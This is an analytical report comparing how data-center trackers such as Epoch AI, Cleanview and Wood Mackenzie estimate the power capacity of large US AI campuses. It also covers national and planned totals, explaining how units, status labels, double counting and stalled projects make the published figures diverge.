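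Converting between IT power and facility power should come late in the comparison because two differences between trackers can cancel out. Epoch lists Amazon's New Carlisle campus at 1,037 MW and Cleanview lists it at 1,101 MW. Cleanview's figure is only 6% higher, although Epoch's is the IT power of 18 buildings and Cleanview's is apparently the facility power of 16.

### Four campuses in autumn 2026

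The table applies the procedure to four of the largest US campuses. Cleanview's figures are from 9 November, and all capacities are in MW.

| Campus | Epoch AI, IT power | Peak PUE | Epoch AI, as facility power | Cleanview, facility power | Does the evidence explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, early November | 946 | 1.4 | 1,324 | 1,836 | Mostly, if a third building had started running |
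| Colossus 2, 30 November | 1,246 | 1.4 | 1,744 | 1,836 | No, but the gap is only 5% |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 | 1.2 | 1,244 | 1,101 | Yes: Epoch counts two more buildings |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 1.2 | 763 | 859 | Probably: the true peak PUE may be about 1.35 |
| Stargate Abilene, operating | 824 | 1.4 | 1,154 | 558 at most | Probably: Cleanview was slow to mark buildings as operating |
| Stargate Abilene, full build-out | 824 | 1.4 | 1,154 | 1,200 | Yes: Cleanview's figure matches the developer's round number |

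The 1,154 MW for Abilene is Epoch's own facility-power figure. For New Carlisle, Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) quoted 1.1 GW from Epoch's May update, when the campus had 910 MW of IT power, which fits a peak PUE of 1.2. The other conversions use Epoch's default values. Cleanview's paying customers don't need to convert because they also get Cleanview's IT capacity figure for each building.

#### New Carlisle

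Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) gives buildings 1 to 16 a combined 910 MW of IT power, or 1,092 MW of facility power. Cleanview's *AWS New Carlisle* lists buildings 1 and 16 at 69 MW each. Sixteen buildings of that size would come to 1,104 MW, almost exactly Cleanview's operating total. The two trackers agree to within about 1% for these buildings.

Nearly all of the remaining gap comes from buildings 17 and 18, which Epoch has counted as running since 19 October. They add 127 MW of IT power, or 152 MW of facility power, to its total. Epoch's latest high-resolution image, from 3 June, shows finished roofs but incomplete generators and cooling equipment. To estimate the start date, Epoch assumed that crews had finished the roofs about a month after 23 December 2025, then added its usual five months between roof and operation, plus four more for testing and the missing equipment.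 Epoch cites no image or company statement that shows the buildings running, so Cleanview's lower total may have been more accurate in early November.

The trackers' agreement on the other 16 buildings is weaker evidence than it looks, because both may have relied on the same permit. Epoch's cooling model doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings, so its analysts used regulatory filings and third-party reports. Cleanview also starts from permits.

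#### Fairwater Atlanta

Microsoft rents this campus in Fayetteville, Georgia, from the developer QTS. Cleanview's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* lists buildings 1 through 4 at 173, 260, 158 and 268 MW. These add up to the 859 MW in Cleanview's national ranking, so that total doesn't include the other QTS buildings planned nearby. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) covers the same four buildings and also counts all of them as operating.

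| Buildings | Epoch AI, IT power | Cleanview, facility power | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 321 MW | 433 MW | 1.35 |
| 3 and 4 | 315 MW | 426 MW | 1.35 |

The remaining possible explanation is a difference in the unit of power. Microsoft is a hyperscaler, which would suggest a peak PUE of 1.2, but a colocation company built the campus, which might justify 1.4. These values give 763 and 890 MW, and Cleanview's total falls between them. The ratio of 1.35 also equals SemiAnalysis's figure for a typical leased data center. The simplest explanation is that the trackers' estimates match for the servers and differ only in how much power they allow for cooling and losses. Such a constant ratio could also mean that both trackers started from the same document.

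#### Stargate Abilene

Cleanview's *Track every data center and power project in the US* lists Abilene at 1,200 MW at full build-out, which matches the 1.2 GW that Crusoe announced and equals 150 MW for each of the eight buildings. Epoch's figure is 46 MW lower, or about 144 MW per building.

The trackers disagree much more about which buildings are operating. Cleanview can't have counted more than three of Abilene's buildings as operating, because Abilene isn't among its ten largest operating campuses, the smallest of which has 558 MW. Cleanview lists building 1 (in *Stargate Abilene*) and building 2 as operating. In August 2026, it still listed building 3 as "planned", although Epoch AI had seen all of the building's power and cooling equipment in place in January.

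Oracle's September statement that it had delivered six buildings strongly favours Epoch's account of those six. At 150 MW each, they would total 900 MW and put Abilene fourth in Cleanview's ranking. Epoch's account of the last two buildings is less certain because Epoch only estimated their opening date.

Cleanview also gives two power figures for the first two buildings. Its profile of the campus lists the first phase as 200 MW, while its pages for the individual buildings add up to 300 MW. The 200 MW is probably IT power, as in Crusoe's announcements.

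The campus total also depends on the site boundary. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026) separately lists a neighbouring Microsoft project with a projected 672 MW of IT power. Crusoe originally planned this project as an extension of the Stargate campus. A tracker that combined the two would show a final IT power of 1,496 MW instead of 824 MW.

#### Colossus 2

With a peak PUE of 1.4, Epoch's early-November figure for Colossus 2 becomes 1,324 MW, still 512 MW below Cleanview's. The gap is about the size of Colossus 1, but Cleanview lists that campus separately, so its Colossus 2 figure is unlikely to include Colossus 1.

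The campus spans Tennessee and Mississippi. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* describes a data-center building of about 1 million square feet in Memphis, a converted warehouse of about 810,000 square feet in Southaven, Mississippi, and a nearby gas power plant that supplies them. Cleanview's national list includes Colossus 2 among the campuses with construction under way, but its *Data centers in Tennessee* (2026) lists no buildings under construction. The unfinished part is therefore probably in Mississippi, and a count of only the Tennessee buildings could miss it.

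In May 2026, Cleanview listed the whole campus as a planned 1,563 MW data center, although according to Epoch about 490 MW of IT power was already running. By August, Cleanview had marked all 1,563 MW as operating. If Cleanview switched the full capacity in a single step, its operating figure would have been too low before the change and possibly too high after it.

Colossus 2 had no utility power when Cleanview described it in May, so its turbines limited how much of the campus could run. Cleanview counted about 59 turbines then, with roughly 1.3 GW of capacity. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon et al., 2026) uses state records that list 69 turbines by August, with a nameplate capacity (rated output under standard conditions) of 1,771 MW. Cleanview's November figure of 1,836 MW is 65 MW higher, so the campus could have drawn that much only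 with more turbines or a new grid connection. Drawing even 1,771 MW would have left no spare turbines for breakdowns and maintenance.

Gauld and colleagues also looked for signs of how heavily the turbines were running, using TEMPO, a NASA satellite instrument that measures nitrogen dioxide hourly. They averaged the measurements over two-week periods, rotated the images so the wind always blew in the same direction, and subtracted the city's usual pollution. They then corrected the results using monitored emissions from seven other power plants.

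Estimated emissions rose 2.4-fold, from 530 kilograms an hour in December 2025 to about 1,250 in August 2026, while turbine capacity more than tripled between February and August. Gauld and colleagues concluded that only part of the installed fleet was running. The December estimate has an error of about 40% either way, so the emissions can't be used to calculate how many megawatts the data center used. But they support treating the turbine total as an upper limit on operating capacity.

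A third building probably explains most of the gap. In August, *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) forecast that a new building called MiniHard would reach 450 to 500 MW about five months after its walls started going up in March. MiniHard is probably what Epoch AI calls Building 3, whose roof was half finished in June. In August, Epoch didn't expect Building 3 to be complete until February 2027. If MiniHard's 450 to 500 MW is facility power, adding it to Epoch's 1,324 MW gives 1,774 to 1,824 MW, almost exactly Cleanview's total.

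Epoch's next change fits this explanation. Between 27 and 30 November, it raised its figure for Colossus 2 by 300 MW of IT power, about half of what it had expected the finished Building 3 to add. The remaining gap with Cleanview's figure is 92 MW. Epoch's summary gives the new total but no reason for the increase, so it isn't certain that Building 3 accounts for it. If it does, Cleanview counted the building at least 18 days before Epoch.

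#### Colossus 1

For the older Memphis campus, Epoch AI estimates 340 MW of IT power, while Cleanview's building page lists 300 MW. Facility power includes IT power and so can't be lower, which means at least one figure is wrong or measures something else.

Cleanview's longer report on the two campuses estimates about 500 MW for Colossus 1, with 300 MW from the grid and 198 MW from 12 turbines. Epoch's 340 MW converts to 476 MW of facility power, which is close to that total. The 300 MW on the building page may therefore exclude the turbines. It could also be IT power, since the company has said the site has "more than 300 MW" without specifying the kind of power.

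Chip counts can also mix up the two campuses. Gauld and colleagues cite roughly 770,000 GPUs for Colossus 2. Cleanview's report lists about 550,000 there, and the company says Colossus 1 has more than 220,000. These add up to about 770,000, so the figure Gauld and colleagues cite probably covers both sites.

### Which campus is the largest

In early November, Epoch ranked New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second, while Cleanview ranked them in the opposite order. The choice of unit was enough to cause this difference. Converting Epoch's figures to facility power, which includes cooling and losses, gives 1,324 MW for Colossus 2 and 1,244 MW for New Carlisle, matching Cleanview's order. Colossus 2 moves ahead because Epoch's default values assign it more power for cooling and losses. After Epoch's late-November update, Colossus 2 ranked first in both units.

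SemiAnalysis ranked a different site first at the start of 2026 because it used a wider site boundary. According to Data Center Richness, SemiAnalysis's top ten put Google's groups of campuses around Omaha and Columbus first and second, and New Carlisle fourth. SemiAnalysis estimated that the Columbus group had more than 1 GW, of which only about 500 MW was for AI. Epoch records each campus separately, so none of Google's sites comes near the top of its list.

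### The same campuses when finished

The two trackers' figures for finished campuses range from identical to more than three times apart. The table uses Epoch's projections from 6 November and its default peak PUEs.

| Campus | Epoch AI, projected IT power | Epoch AI, as facility power | Cleanview, full build-out | Cleanview relative to Epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate New Mexico (Project Jupiter) | 1,750 MW | 2,450 MW | 2,450 MW | Equal |
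| New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 2,310 MW | 2,202 MW | 5% lower |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 2,716 MW | 2,401 MW | 12% lower |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 2,143 MW | 2,844 MW | 33% higher |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | 1,632 MW | 1,958 MW | 6,500 MW | 3.3 times |

The exact match in New Mexico probably means that both trackers used the same announced or permitted figure.

At New Carlisle, Cleanview's final capacity is exactly twice its operating capacity, as it would be if all 32 buildings were the same size. Epoch took the power of the last 14 buildings from an air permit filed in May 2026. Each has about 63 MW of IT power, compared with 57 MW for each of the first 16, which accounts for the 5% difference.

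The gap at Hyperion is too large for any plausible PUE or measurement error to explain. Epoch expects the 1,632 MW it counts there to be complete in 2028, and Cleanview probably includes later phases that Epoch leaves out. A difference in scope may also explain the gap at Colossus 2. State regulators have permitted about 1.2 GW of permanent turbines for the site, and Cleanview reports an order for another 1.9 GW. Together these turbines could supply more power than Epoch's projection requires, but turbine orders don't prove that the company will put up more buildings. Neither tracker has published an explanation for the 12% gap in Wisconsin, which is small enough to be ordinary error.

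### What SemiAnalysis has published free

SemiAnalysis sells its site records, but its articles contain some figures that readers can compare with other trackers'. SemiAnalysis published the first row below in September 2025, and the other three come from an August 2026 article by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues.

| Subject | SemiAnalysis | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling at Colossus 2 | 119 chillers, about 200 MW, on 22 August 2025 | Epoch: 121 chillers, 200 MW, on 8 September 2025 |
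| Southaven power plant, early | 27 turbines, about 495 MW, in February 2026 | Cleanview: 27 turbines, 495 MW, in late 2025 |
| Southaven power plant, later | 69 turbines, more than 1.2 GW, in July 2026 | State records: 69 turbines, 1,771 MW nameplate, by August 2026 |
| All SpaceX computing | 2 GW by the end of 2026 | Epoch: about 1.6 GW of IT power at Colossus 1 and 2 at the end of November |

The chiller counts are the best evidence in the table. SemiAnalysis estimated that 200 MW of cooling was enough for about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. A later SpaceX disclosure confirmed the estimate, describing a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200s with about 210 MW of "compute power".

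Trackers can agree on the number of turbines and still report very different capacities. SemiAnalysis gives only a lower bound for the capacity of the 69 turbines. The state records list each unit's expected local output separately from its nameplate capacity, because heat and other site conditions affect how much a turbine can produce. A tracker that adds up nameplate capacities will overstate the power available on a hot day.

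The SpaceX total is harder to compare because the article doesn't specify whether the 2 GW is IT power or facility power. If it is IT power, SpaceX would need about 400 MW more in December than Epoch had counted in November. If it is facility power, Epoch's figure already converts to about 2.2 GW.

### Trackers against company claims

#### The gigawatt at Colossus 2

In January 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. Epoch disputed this on 19 January, estimating that the site had about 350 MW of cooling, too little to run 550,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at full power even in winter. It expected the campus to reach 1 GW in May. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, which 3DTested republished, concluded that the announcement may have been premature.

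SpaceX's securities filing later supplied the company's own numbers. It lists a first cluster with about 210 MW of compute power, a second with 220 MW, and a further expansion of more than 400 MW. Epoch matched these to its satellite images and revised its timeline:

| Date | IT power | Facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2026 | 239 MW | 335 MW |
| 6 April 2026 | 490 MW | 686 MW |
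| 15 June 2026 | 946 MW | 1,324 MW |

By this timeline, Musk's figure was about three times too high for facility power and four times too high for IT power. Even if the second cluster had already been running in January, the two together would have had only 430 MW of compute power.

The power supply data support the same conclusion and don't depend on Epoch's cooling model. SemiAnalysis counted 27 turbines with about 495 MW of capacity at the Southaven plant in February, and the campus had no grid connection. The site therefore could not have been drawing a gigawatt in January, whichever definition Musk had in mind.

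Epoch's estimate of 350 MW was higher than the 239 MW of IT power it now records for January, but the two figures are compatible. Crews usually install cooling equipment before the servers that need it, so cooling capacity at a growing site is an upper limit on what is running.

The campus passed 1 GW of facility power sometime between early April and mid-June, so Epoch AI's forecast of May was much better than the February date it gave at launch.

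The June figure has weaker support than the January one. SpaceX's filing described the last expansion as a coming phase, so Epoch had to judge whether it had happened. Epoch's count of the cooling equipment supported about 850 MW of IT power and its count of the turbines about 900 MW, while the filing implied 946 MW. Epoch used the filing's number, the highest of the three. Since SpaceX wrote "over" 400 MW, the true capacity could have been even higher.

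Company statements aren't always too high. In April 2026, Oracle's figure for Abilene was well below Epoch's, and Epoch lowered its estimate. In October 2025, Amazon said about 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, which matched Epoch's estimate for the first seven buildings at New Carlisle.

#### Two sites seen from above

The Federation of American Scientists' study tested what satellite images can show at two sites, Colossus 1 and the Ajman data center that Khazna is building in the United Arab Emirates. Its author had worked on Epoch's satellite analysis and used material from that project, so the study isn't an independent check on Epoch.

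The author identified three electrical substations at Colossus 1. The Memphis utility had published capacities for two of them, 8 MW and 150 MW. The third looked about as large as the 150 MW one, so the author inferred a similar capacity. The utility stated that the planned addition was 150 MW, for a site total of 300 MW. Comparing the substations' sizes worked here, but it needed a nearby substation of known capacity and measured only the grid supply.

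Overhead images were more useful for checking the turbines. Aerial photographs showed 35 in spring 2025, when the company was seeking permission for only 15. A satellite image showed 12 in October 2025, after locals had complained and the company had received a permit for 15. Counting turbines requires no model, so these counts are more reliable than any estimate in megawatts.

The study also reports that Epoch's power estimates for the site, which ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, were in line with the published 300 MW. This is a weak test because the top of the range is two and a half times the bottom and the 300 MW excludes the turbines. Cleanview's total of about 500 MW would be at the top of the range.

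The Ajman site provided a check on the timing of company announcements. Khazna announced in October 2024 that work had begun on a 100 MW data center with 20 halls of 5 MW each. A free satellite image from the day before showed the outline of the site and disturbed ground, so that claim was accurate. The later announcement about the steel structures was inaccurate, unless Khazna used that term in an unusual way.

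Khazna's first completion date was also too optimistic. The company originally expected the site to operate by the third quarter of 2025, less than a year after work began. The study gives 18 to 30 months as the usual time from concept to commissioning. In April 2025, Khazna moved the initial phase's date to December 2026, about 26 months after the start. An image from November 2025 showed crews still working on the roof, which fits the revised date and rules out the original one.

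## Comparing national totals and planned capacity

Published totals for US data centers in 2026 range from 13 GW to 434 GW, a far wider spread than trackers show for any single campus. Figures for a single campus differ mostly because trackers use different units, dates, project stages or site boundaries. A national total also depends on which kinds of site the compiler includes, how many it has found, and how early in a project's life it starts counting. The last factor usually matters most, because announced projects add up to several times the capacity that is running.

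### The published totals

451 Research, part of S&P Global, estimates that US grids supplied data centers with about 64.4 GW in 2025, 25% more than the year before (S&P Global, *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets*, 2026). In *Data Centres*, the property consultancy Knight Frank forecasts 32.2 GW of live IT capacity for all of North America in the same year.

Planned totals vary even more. The headline of a January press release by Aterio (2026) gives 169.65 GW announced in 2025. The investment-research firm Bernstein, which also uses Aterio's data, puts the North American pipeline at 295 GW, according to *数据中心项目管道* (Dillard, 2026), a Chinese summary of its work. Baxtel's *Global Data Center Intelligence* advertises 238 GW planned worldwide. Wood Mackenzie's US total had reached 434 GW by autumn 2026, according to *Welcome to the biggest power build-out since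 WWII*, a Reuters Plus article that the consultancy sponsored.

| Source | Date | Region | Total | Unit | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 96 sites | Late November 2026 | World | 15.1 GW, or 19.6 GW | IT power, or facility power | Large AI sites |
| Epoch AI, 99 sites | End of November 2026 | World | 15.7 GW, or 20.4 GW | IT power, or facility power | Large AI sites |
| Knight Frank | 2025 | North America | 32.2 GW live | IT power | Colocation and companies' own sites |
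| Cleanview (2026), earlier version | June 2026 | US | 24.4 GW operating, 333.4 GW planned | Not stated | All kinds, including crypto |
| Cleanview, later version | June 2026 | US | 31.3 GW operating, 331.7 GW planned | Not stated | The same |
| Cleanview | July 2026 | US | 55.3 GW operating, 370.1 GW planned | Not stated | The same |
| S&P Global (451 Research) | 2025 | US | 64.4 GW | Grid power for whole facilities | Hyperscale, leased and crypto |
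| Aterio | During 2025 | US | 169.65 GW announced | Not stated | New announcements |
| Dillard (Bernstein) | April 2026 | North America | 295 GW pipeline, 59 GW under construction | Not stated | Aterio's records |
| Baxtel | Undated | World | 238 GW planned, 40.5 GW under construction | Not stated | All kinds, including crypto |
| Reuters Plus (Wood Mackenzie) | Autumn 2026 | US | 434 GW | Not stated | All disclosed projects |

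Baxtel's total for planned capacity worldwide is smaller than Cleanview's for the United States alone. Either Baxtel is missing many projects or Cleanview lists proposals that Baxtel excludes.

Aterio's 169.65 GW covers one year of announcements, while most of the other planned figures are running totals. The press release doesn't define "announced" or explain whether the figure leaves out projects that developers dropped later in the year. Some of the capacity figures are also estimates. For one proposed campus of 31 buildings, Aterio estimated 1.3 GW by scaling up from earlier filings in which seven buildings totaled about 300 MW. Bernstein's pipeline figure from Aterio's data rose from 94 GW in April 2025 to 226 GW that December, so 170 GW of new announcements over the full year is plausible. But most of those projects would already be in the 226 GW, so adding the two figures would count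 them twice.

#### From 32 GW to 64 GW

Knight Frank's figure is half of 451 Research's, although Knight Frank covers a larger region. Part of the gap comes from comparing IT power with facility power. With a peak PUE of 1.3 to 1.4, Knight Frank's 32.2 GW of IT power is equivalent to 42 to 45 GW of facility power. The remaining gap of 19 to 22 GW probably includes crypto mines, which Knight Frank doesn't mention, and data centers that only one firm counts.

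The 64.4 GW can't be an average load either. 451 Research forecasts 183.2 GW for 2030, or about 1,600 terawatt-hours if data centers drew that much all year. The federal estimate by Smith, Hubbard and colleagues for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours, an average of 74 GW. Even if the two groups expect different amounts of construction, 451 Research's figure looks much more like peak demand, and multiplying it by the 8,760 hours in a year would greatly overstate energy use.

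#### Cleanview's moving total

Cleanview's operating total rose from 24.4 GW in its first June version to 55.3 GW in July. New construction can't account for most of the increase, as with Cleanview's count of buildings. Developers started work on only 8.4 GW in the third quarter, according to a Cleanview analysis cited in Baxtel's *Data Center News* (2026).

The planned total rose by just 11% over the same period. The ratio of planned to operating capacity therefore fell from 14 in the first June version to less than 7 in July, so a headline figure for the boom based on that ratio could have halved within weeks. By November, Cleanview's free page gave national counts of buildings but no national total in megawatts.

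The lowest published figure also comes from Cleanview's records. The Axios article *Mapped* (Sergent, 2026) gives "today's" capacity as 13.2 GW and says that 250 planned data centers would increase it more than sevenfold. Cleanview listed more than 3,000 data centers at the time, so both numbers must describe a subset that the article doesn't identify.

### How status labels set the planned total

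Wood Mackenzie sorts projects into 13 statuses, which Scollard defines. DC Byte, a market-research company that tracks more than 8,000 data centers worldwide, uses four broader groups, all measured in IT power and defined in its *Global Data Centre Index* (2024). The last column below shows roughly how the two systems match.

| Wood Mackenzie status | What has happened | Nearest DC Byte group |
|---|---|---|
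| Disclosed | Filings or press releases describe a concrete project | Early stage |
| Zoning application, rezoning | The developer has asked to change the land's permitted use, or the change is under way | Early stage |
| Land acquired | The developer has the land but hasn't begun formal permitting | Early stage |
| Permitting | The developer is seeking building, environmental or utility permits | Early stage |
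| Conditional use permit, local approval | Local authorities have agreed, sometimes with conditions | Early stage or committed |
| Permitted | The developer has every permit | Committed, if it also has land and power |
| Construction | Anything from groundbreaking to final testing | Committed at first, then under construction |
| Operational | The building is in commercial service | Live |
| Cancelled, withdrawn, denied | The developer ended the project, the developer pulled its application, or regulators refused it | None |

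DC Byte counts live, under-construction and committed capacity as "qualified" and excludes early-stage projects. In Finland, 84% of capacity is early stage, according to DC Byte's *2026 Global Data Centre Index Report* (2026), so the full total is about six times the qualified one. The "committed" label involves judgment, because DC Byte also gives it to projects that lack some approvals if the operator has a strong record. In several major markets, committed capacity was more than twice the capacity under construction, according to DC Byte's *2026 Data Centre Outlook* (2026).

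Wood Mackenzie publishes both its total and the share that is moving forward. The figures for the end of 2025 are from Wood Mackenzie's *Newly added US data center capacity slows down considerably in Q4 2025*, and those for the first quarter of 2026 are from Connelly's *US data centre developers prioritise existing project pipelines* (2026).

| Date | All disclosed projects | Under active development | Past permitting |
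|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 241 GW | 33%, or 80 GW | Not given |
| First quarter of 2026 | 331 GW | 43%, or 142 GW | 32%, or 106 GW |
| Autumn 2026 | 434 GW | 63%, or 273 GW | 45%, or 195 GW |

By autumn, 67% of the projects had passed permitting, but they made up only 45% of the capacity because the largest projects tend to be the least advanced. Eight very large projects, all in an early phase, accounted for $460 billion of planned spending.

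The table also contains a large revision. Wood Mackenzie added 36 GW of disclosed capacity in the first quarter, but its total rose by 90 GW. Some of the difference comes from a change to the previous quarter's figure. The firm first reported 25 GW of additions for late 2025, then described the 36 GW as a 19% fall, which implies about 44 GW. It had apparently found or enlarged many projects after publication. Comparing the 36 GW with the original 25 GW would give a 44% rise instead of a 19% fall.

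Planned capacity can also be counted by utility contracts. Connelly reports that in the first quarter, US utilities had signed construction or supply agreements for 195 GW of large loads, nearly twice the capacity that had passed permitting. Signed agreements and permits are both evidence of commitment, but a developer can have one long before the other.

#### Under construction

Totals for capacity under construction also differ several-fold, although they should be firmer. The Real Deal's *Data center construction dented by permitting, power issues* (2026) cites a total of 5.99 GW at the end of 2025 from the property-services company CBRE. Bernstein's total for North America that December was 42.1 GW. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026) reports that the energy research firm BloombergNEF counted just over 23 GW of IT capacity worldwide three months earlier.

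CBRE's figure is probably so low because the company concentrates on established markets. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports 10.9 GW of capacity across all CBRE's primary markets, while 451 Research forecasts 16.6 GW of grid demand this year for Virginia alone. Definitions also contribute, since Wood Mackenzie counts a project as under construction once crews break ground, but DC Byte does so only once they are installing electrical and cooling equipment, which may be many months later.

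### One pipeline, five totals

Suppose that a region has five projects that aren't yet running, with 5,000 MW of IT power between them:

- **Project A**, 150 MW, where crews are installing cooling equipment
- **Project B**, 250 MW, where crews are laying foundations
- **Project C**, 400 MW, which has land, power and every permit
- **Project D**, 1,200 MW, which has land but no permits
- **Project E**, 3,000 MW, which has only a press release

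| Cut-off | Projects counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical and cooling equipment going in | A | 150 MW |
| Work started on site | A and B | 400 MW |
| Land, power and permits secured | A, B and C | 800 MW |
| Land acquired | A to D | 2,000 MW |
| Announced | A to E | 5,000 MW |

The largest total in the table is 33 times the smallest, though every figure is correct. Three of the five projects have all their permits, but they account for only 16% of the capacity. If the developer cancelled Project E, the announced total would fall by 60%, but the capacity likely to open soon would not change.

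Real pipelines are similarly concentrated in a few large projects. The nine largest planned records on Cleanview's later June list totaled 63.8 GW, about a fifth of the list's planned capacity and twice its operating capacity. Six of the nine had no expected opening year.

### Counting the same megawatts twice

A developer who wants to build one 500 MW campus may look for land and power in three counties at once. A tracker that lists all three proposals would count 1,500 MW. Utility totals are especially prone to this double counting because each utility sees only the applications it receives. US utilities have reported more than 1,000 GW of data-center applications, over twice Wood Mackenzie's disclosed total. Duplicate requests and unannounced projects may each explain some of the difference. Trackers can look for the same developer in several places, but shell companies hide many of the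 matches. Wood Mackenzie's dataset has no field that marks two sites as alternatives.

Double counting is easier to avoid with campuses and their phases. In Wood Mackenzie's data, a "site" is either a campus or a data center outside any campus, so a user who adds up only the site records counts each place once. The total still depends on which capacity column the user adds up. One of Scollard's examples is a campus with 80 MW in development, in phases of 50 and 30 MW, and 200 MW planned once complete. A total of planned capacity would include another 120 MW that isn't in either phase.

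Adding operating capacity to the full build-out of unfinished campuses causes a similar error, because it counts twice any capacity already running there. The ten largest US campuses where Cleanview sees construction would total 30.1 GW at full build-out. At least 3.9 GW of that is already running, at Colossus 2, New Carlisle and QTS Richmond.

Energy databases can also count the same capacity twice by listing both a data center and the power plant that will supply it. Thomas lists a 2.45 GW on-site plant for Project Jupiter in New Mexico, and Cleanview lists the campus itself at 2.45 GW. Adding both would give 4.9 GW. National totals can overlap in the same way. Martos reports in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* that 378 GW of US gas-fired capacity is in development, driven by data centers. Much of it would supply projects already in the data-center trackers,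 so adding the full 378 GW to their totals would overstate demand.

451 Research's total, by contrast, is too low because it covers only grid power and leaves out on-site plants. About 2 GW of on-site generation was running at US data centers in mid-2026, most of it at Colossus 1 and 2. The omission is small today but will grow if developers build even a modest part of the 90 GW that Thomas found in their plans.

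### Projects that stall

Developers rarely announce that they have given up, so a stalled project can stay in a planned total for years. Aterio reported in January 2026 that Fermi America had told investors that the main tenant for its Matador campus in Texas had withdrawn. The company said the project would continue, and in June Cleanview still listed the campus's 11 GW as planned.

Bernstein puts such projects in a separate "stranded" class, outside the 295 GW pipeline. This class grew from 0.9 GW in April 2025 to 32.4 GW a year later. According to Sergent, Cleanview's complete list in August 2026 included 45 cancelled projects and about 450 without a completion date. The cancelled projects were probably outside the planned total, because each June version had 40 records that were neither operating nor planned, which is close to the number of cancellations. If those 40 were cancelled projects,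 Cleanview's planned total in June included sites under construction, which it now counts separately.

Counts of failed projects also depend on labels. In February 2026, Sightline Climate's database had only nine cancelled projects, but more than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 had been late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted at least 75 projects delayed or cancelled in the first three months of 2026, Fortune (2026) reports. That count combines delays with cancellations, but only cancelled projects should be subtracted from a long-term total.

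### Virginia or Texas

In *There's an awful lot we don't know about data centers*, Yglesias (2026) compares two charts of the leading states for existing and planned data centers. The Pew Research Center's chart, which counts data centers, shows Virginia modestly ahead of Texas. A chart from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, measures gigawatts instead and shows Virginia with more than twice as much as Texas. The charts also use different underlying data, and the Manhattan Institute counts much vaguer proposals as "planned" than Pew does.

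| Source | What it measures | Virginia | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Existing and planned data centers | 685 | 466 |
| Hispa (2026), in *Q4 2026 Data Center Activity Report* | Active and in-development projects | 758 | 804 |
| S&P Global (451 Research) | Forecast grid demand in 2026 | 16.6 GW | 13.5 GW |
| Connelly (Wood Mackenzie), first quarter of 2026 | Planned capacity | Not in the top two | More than 96 GW, the most of any state |

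Yglesias guesses that Texas has smaller data centers on average. That may be true of existing buildings, but Wood Mackenzie's figures suggest the reverse for planned ones, with Texas first and Ohio second. Counting gigawatts and including vague plans should both raise Texas's ranking, so neither choice explains the Manhattan Institute's result. The underlying data is more likely the cause, which makes it the first thing to check before citing either chart.

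Even within a single source, states with similar totals can have different shares of projects still in development. Hispa's figures, from the land-data company LandGate, rank California third with 402 projects, most of them already running. Georgia has 397, and far more of them are still in development.

### Choosing a total

| Question | Most useful figure | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| How much AI capacity do the largest known sites have? | Epoch AI's operating sites | They hold only about half of the world's AI compute |
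| How much grid power do US data centers need at peak? | 451 Research's total | It includes crypto mines and leaves out on-site power |
| What will open in the next year or two? | Buildings under construction, with expected dates | Many will open late |
| How much new demand should a utility prepare for? | Signed supply agreements in its own area | Customers may use less than they reserve |
| Where might residents face a proposal? | Every disclosed project | Many will never be built |
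| Is construction speeding up? | Construction starts or openings per quarter | Trackers find some projects late |

Yglesias wanted to answer the last question for 2025 but couldn't find the data. Counts of announcements are a poor substitute because they can keep rising while construction slows. LandGate recorded 819 new US projects in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 764 in all of 2025, but Cleanview found that developers started work on 65 buildings in the third quarter, down from 96 in the second.

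Even signed agreements differ in quality. Wood Mackenzie rates over a third of the utility commitments in the PJM grid region as high confidence, but classes 86% of those in ERCOT, the Texas grid, as speculative or still in early study.

### Why announced capacity isn't a forecast

An announced total can include projects planned for 2027, others planned for 2040, and some with no date. At the pace of the year to April 2026, builders would need ten years to complete Bernstein's 295 GW pipeline. New developers also have a reason to announce early, because gigawatt-scale plans bring publicity. SemiAnalysis warns that it can take more than four years to go from buying land to delivering a data center, so a newcomer's promise to open within a year deserves suspicion.

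Forecasters expect much less capacity than developers announce. BloombergNEF projects 118 GW of installed US capacity in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035, according to a forum post titled *Latest BloombergNEF US data center capacity forecast*. The 2035 figure includes capacity already running today but is less than half of Wood Mackenzie's pipeline. Rystad Energy assessed announced projects individually in *Renewables and Power Outlook 2026* (2026) and judged that over half of the capacity is unlikely to exist by 2035.

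A planner can make a rough forecast from a pipeline by multiplying each project's capacity by its chance of opening before a chosen date, then adding the results. For the five invented projects, chances of 95, 90, 60, 25 and 5% give about 1,060 MW, a fifth of the announced total. But raising Project E's chance from 5% to 20% would increase the forecast to about 1,510 MW. Because the project least likely to open has the largest effect on the forecast, the percentages should come from a record of how earlier projects at each stage turned out.

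Discounting planned capacity too heavily is also a mistake. In June 2025, 451 Research expected US data centers to need 58 GW by the end of that year, but they needed 64.4 GW. 451 Research has since raised its 2030 forecast from 117.1 to 183.2 GW, and BloombergNEF has raised its 2030 forecast by 52% since December 2025. Pipelines also leave out unannounced projects. This hardly matters for 2027, because anything due to open then should already be under construction, but by 2035 a large share of new capacity could come from sites that no tracker lists today.
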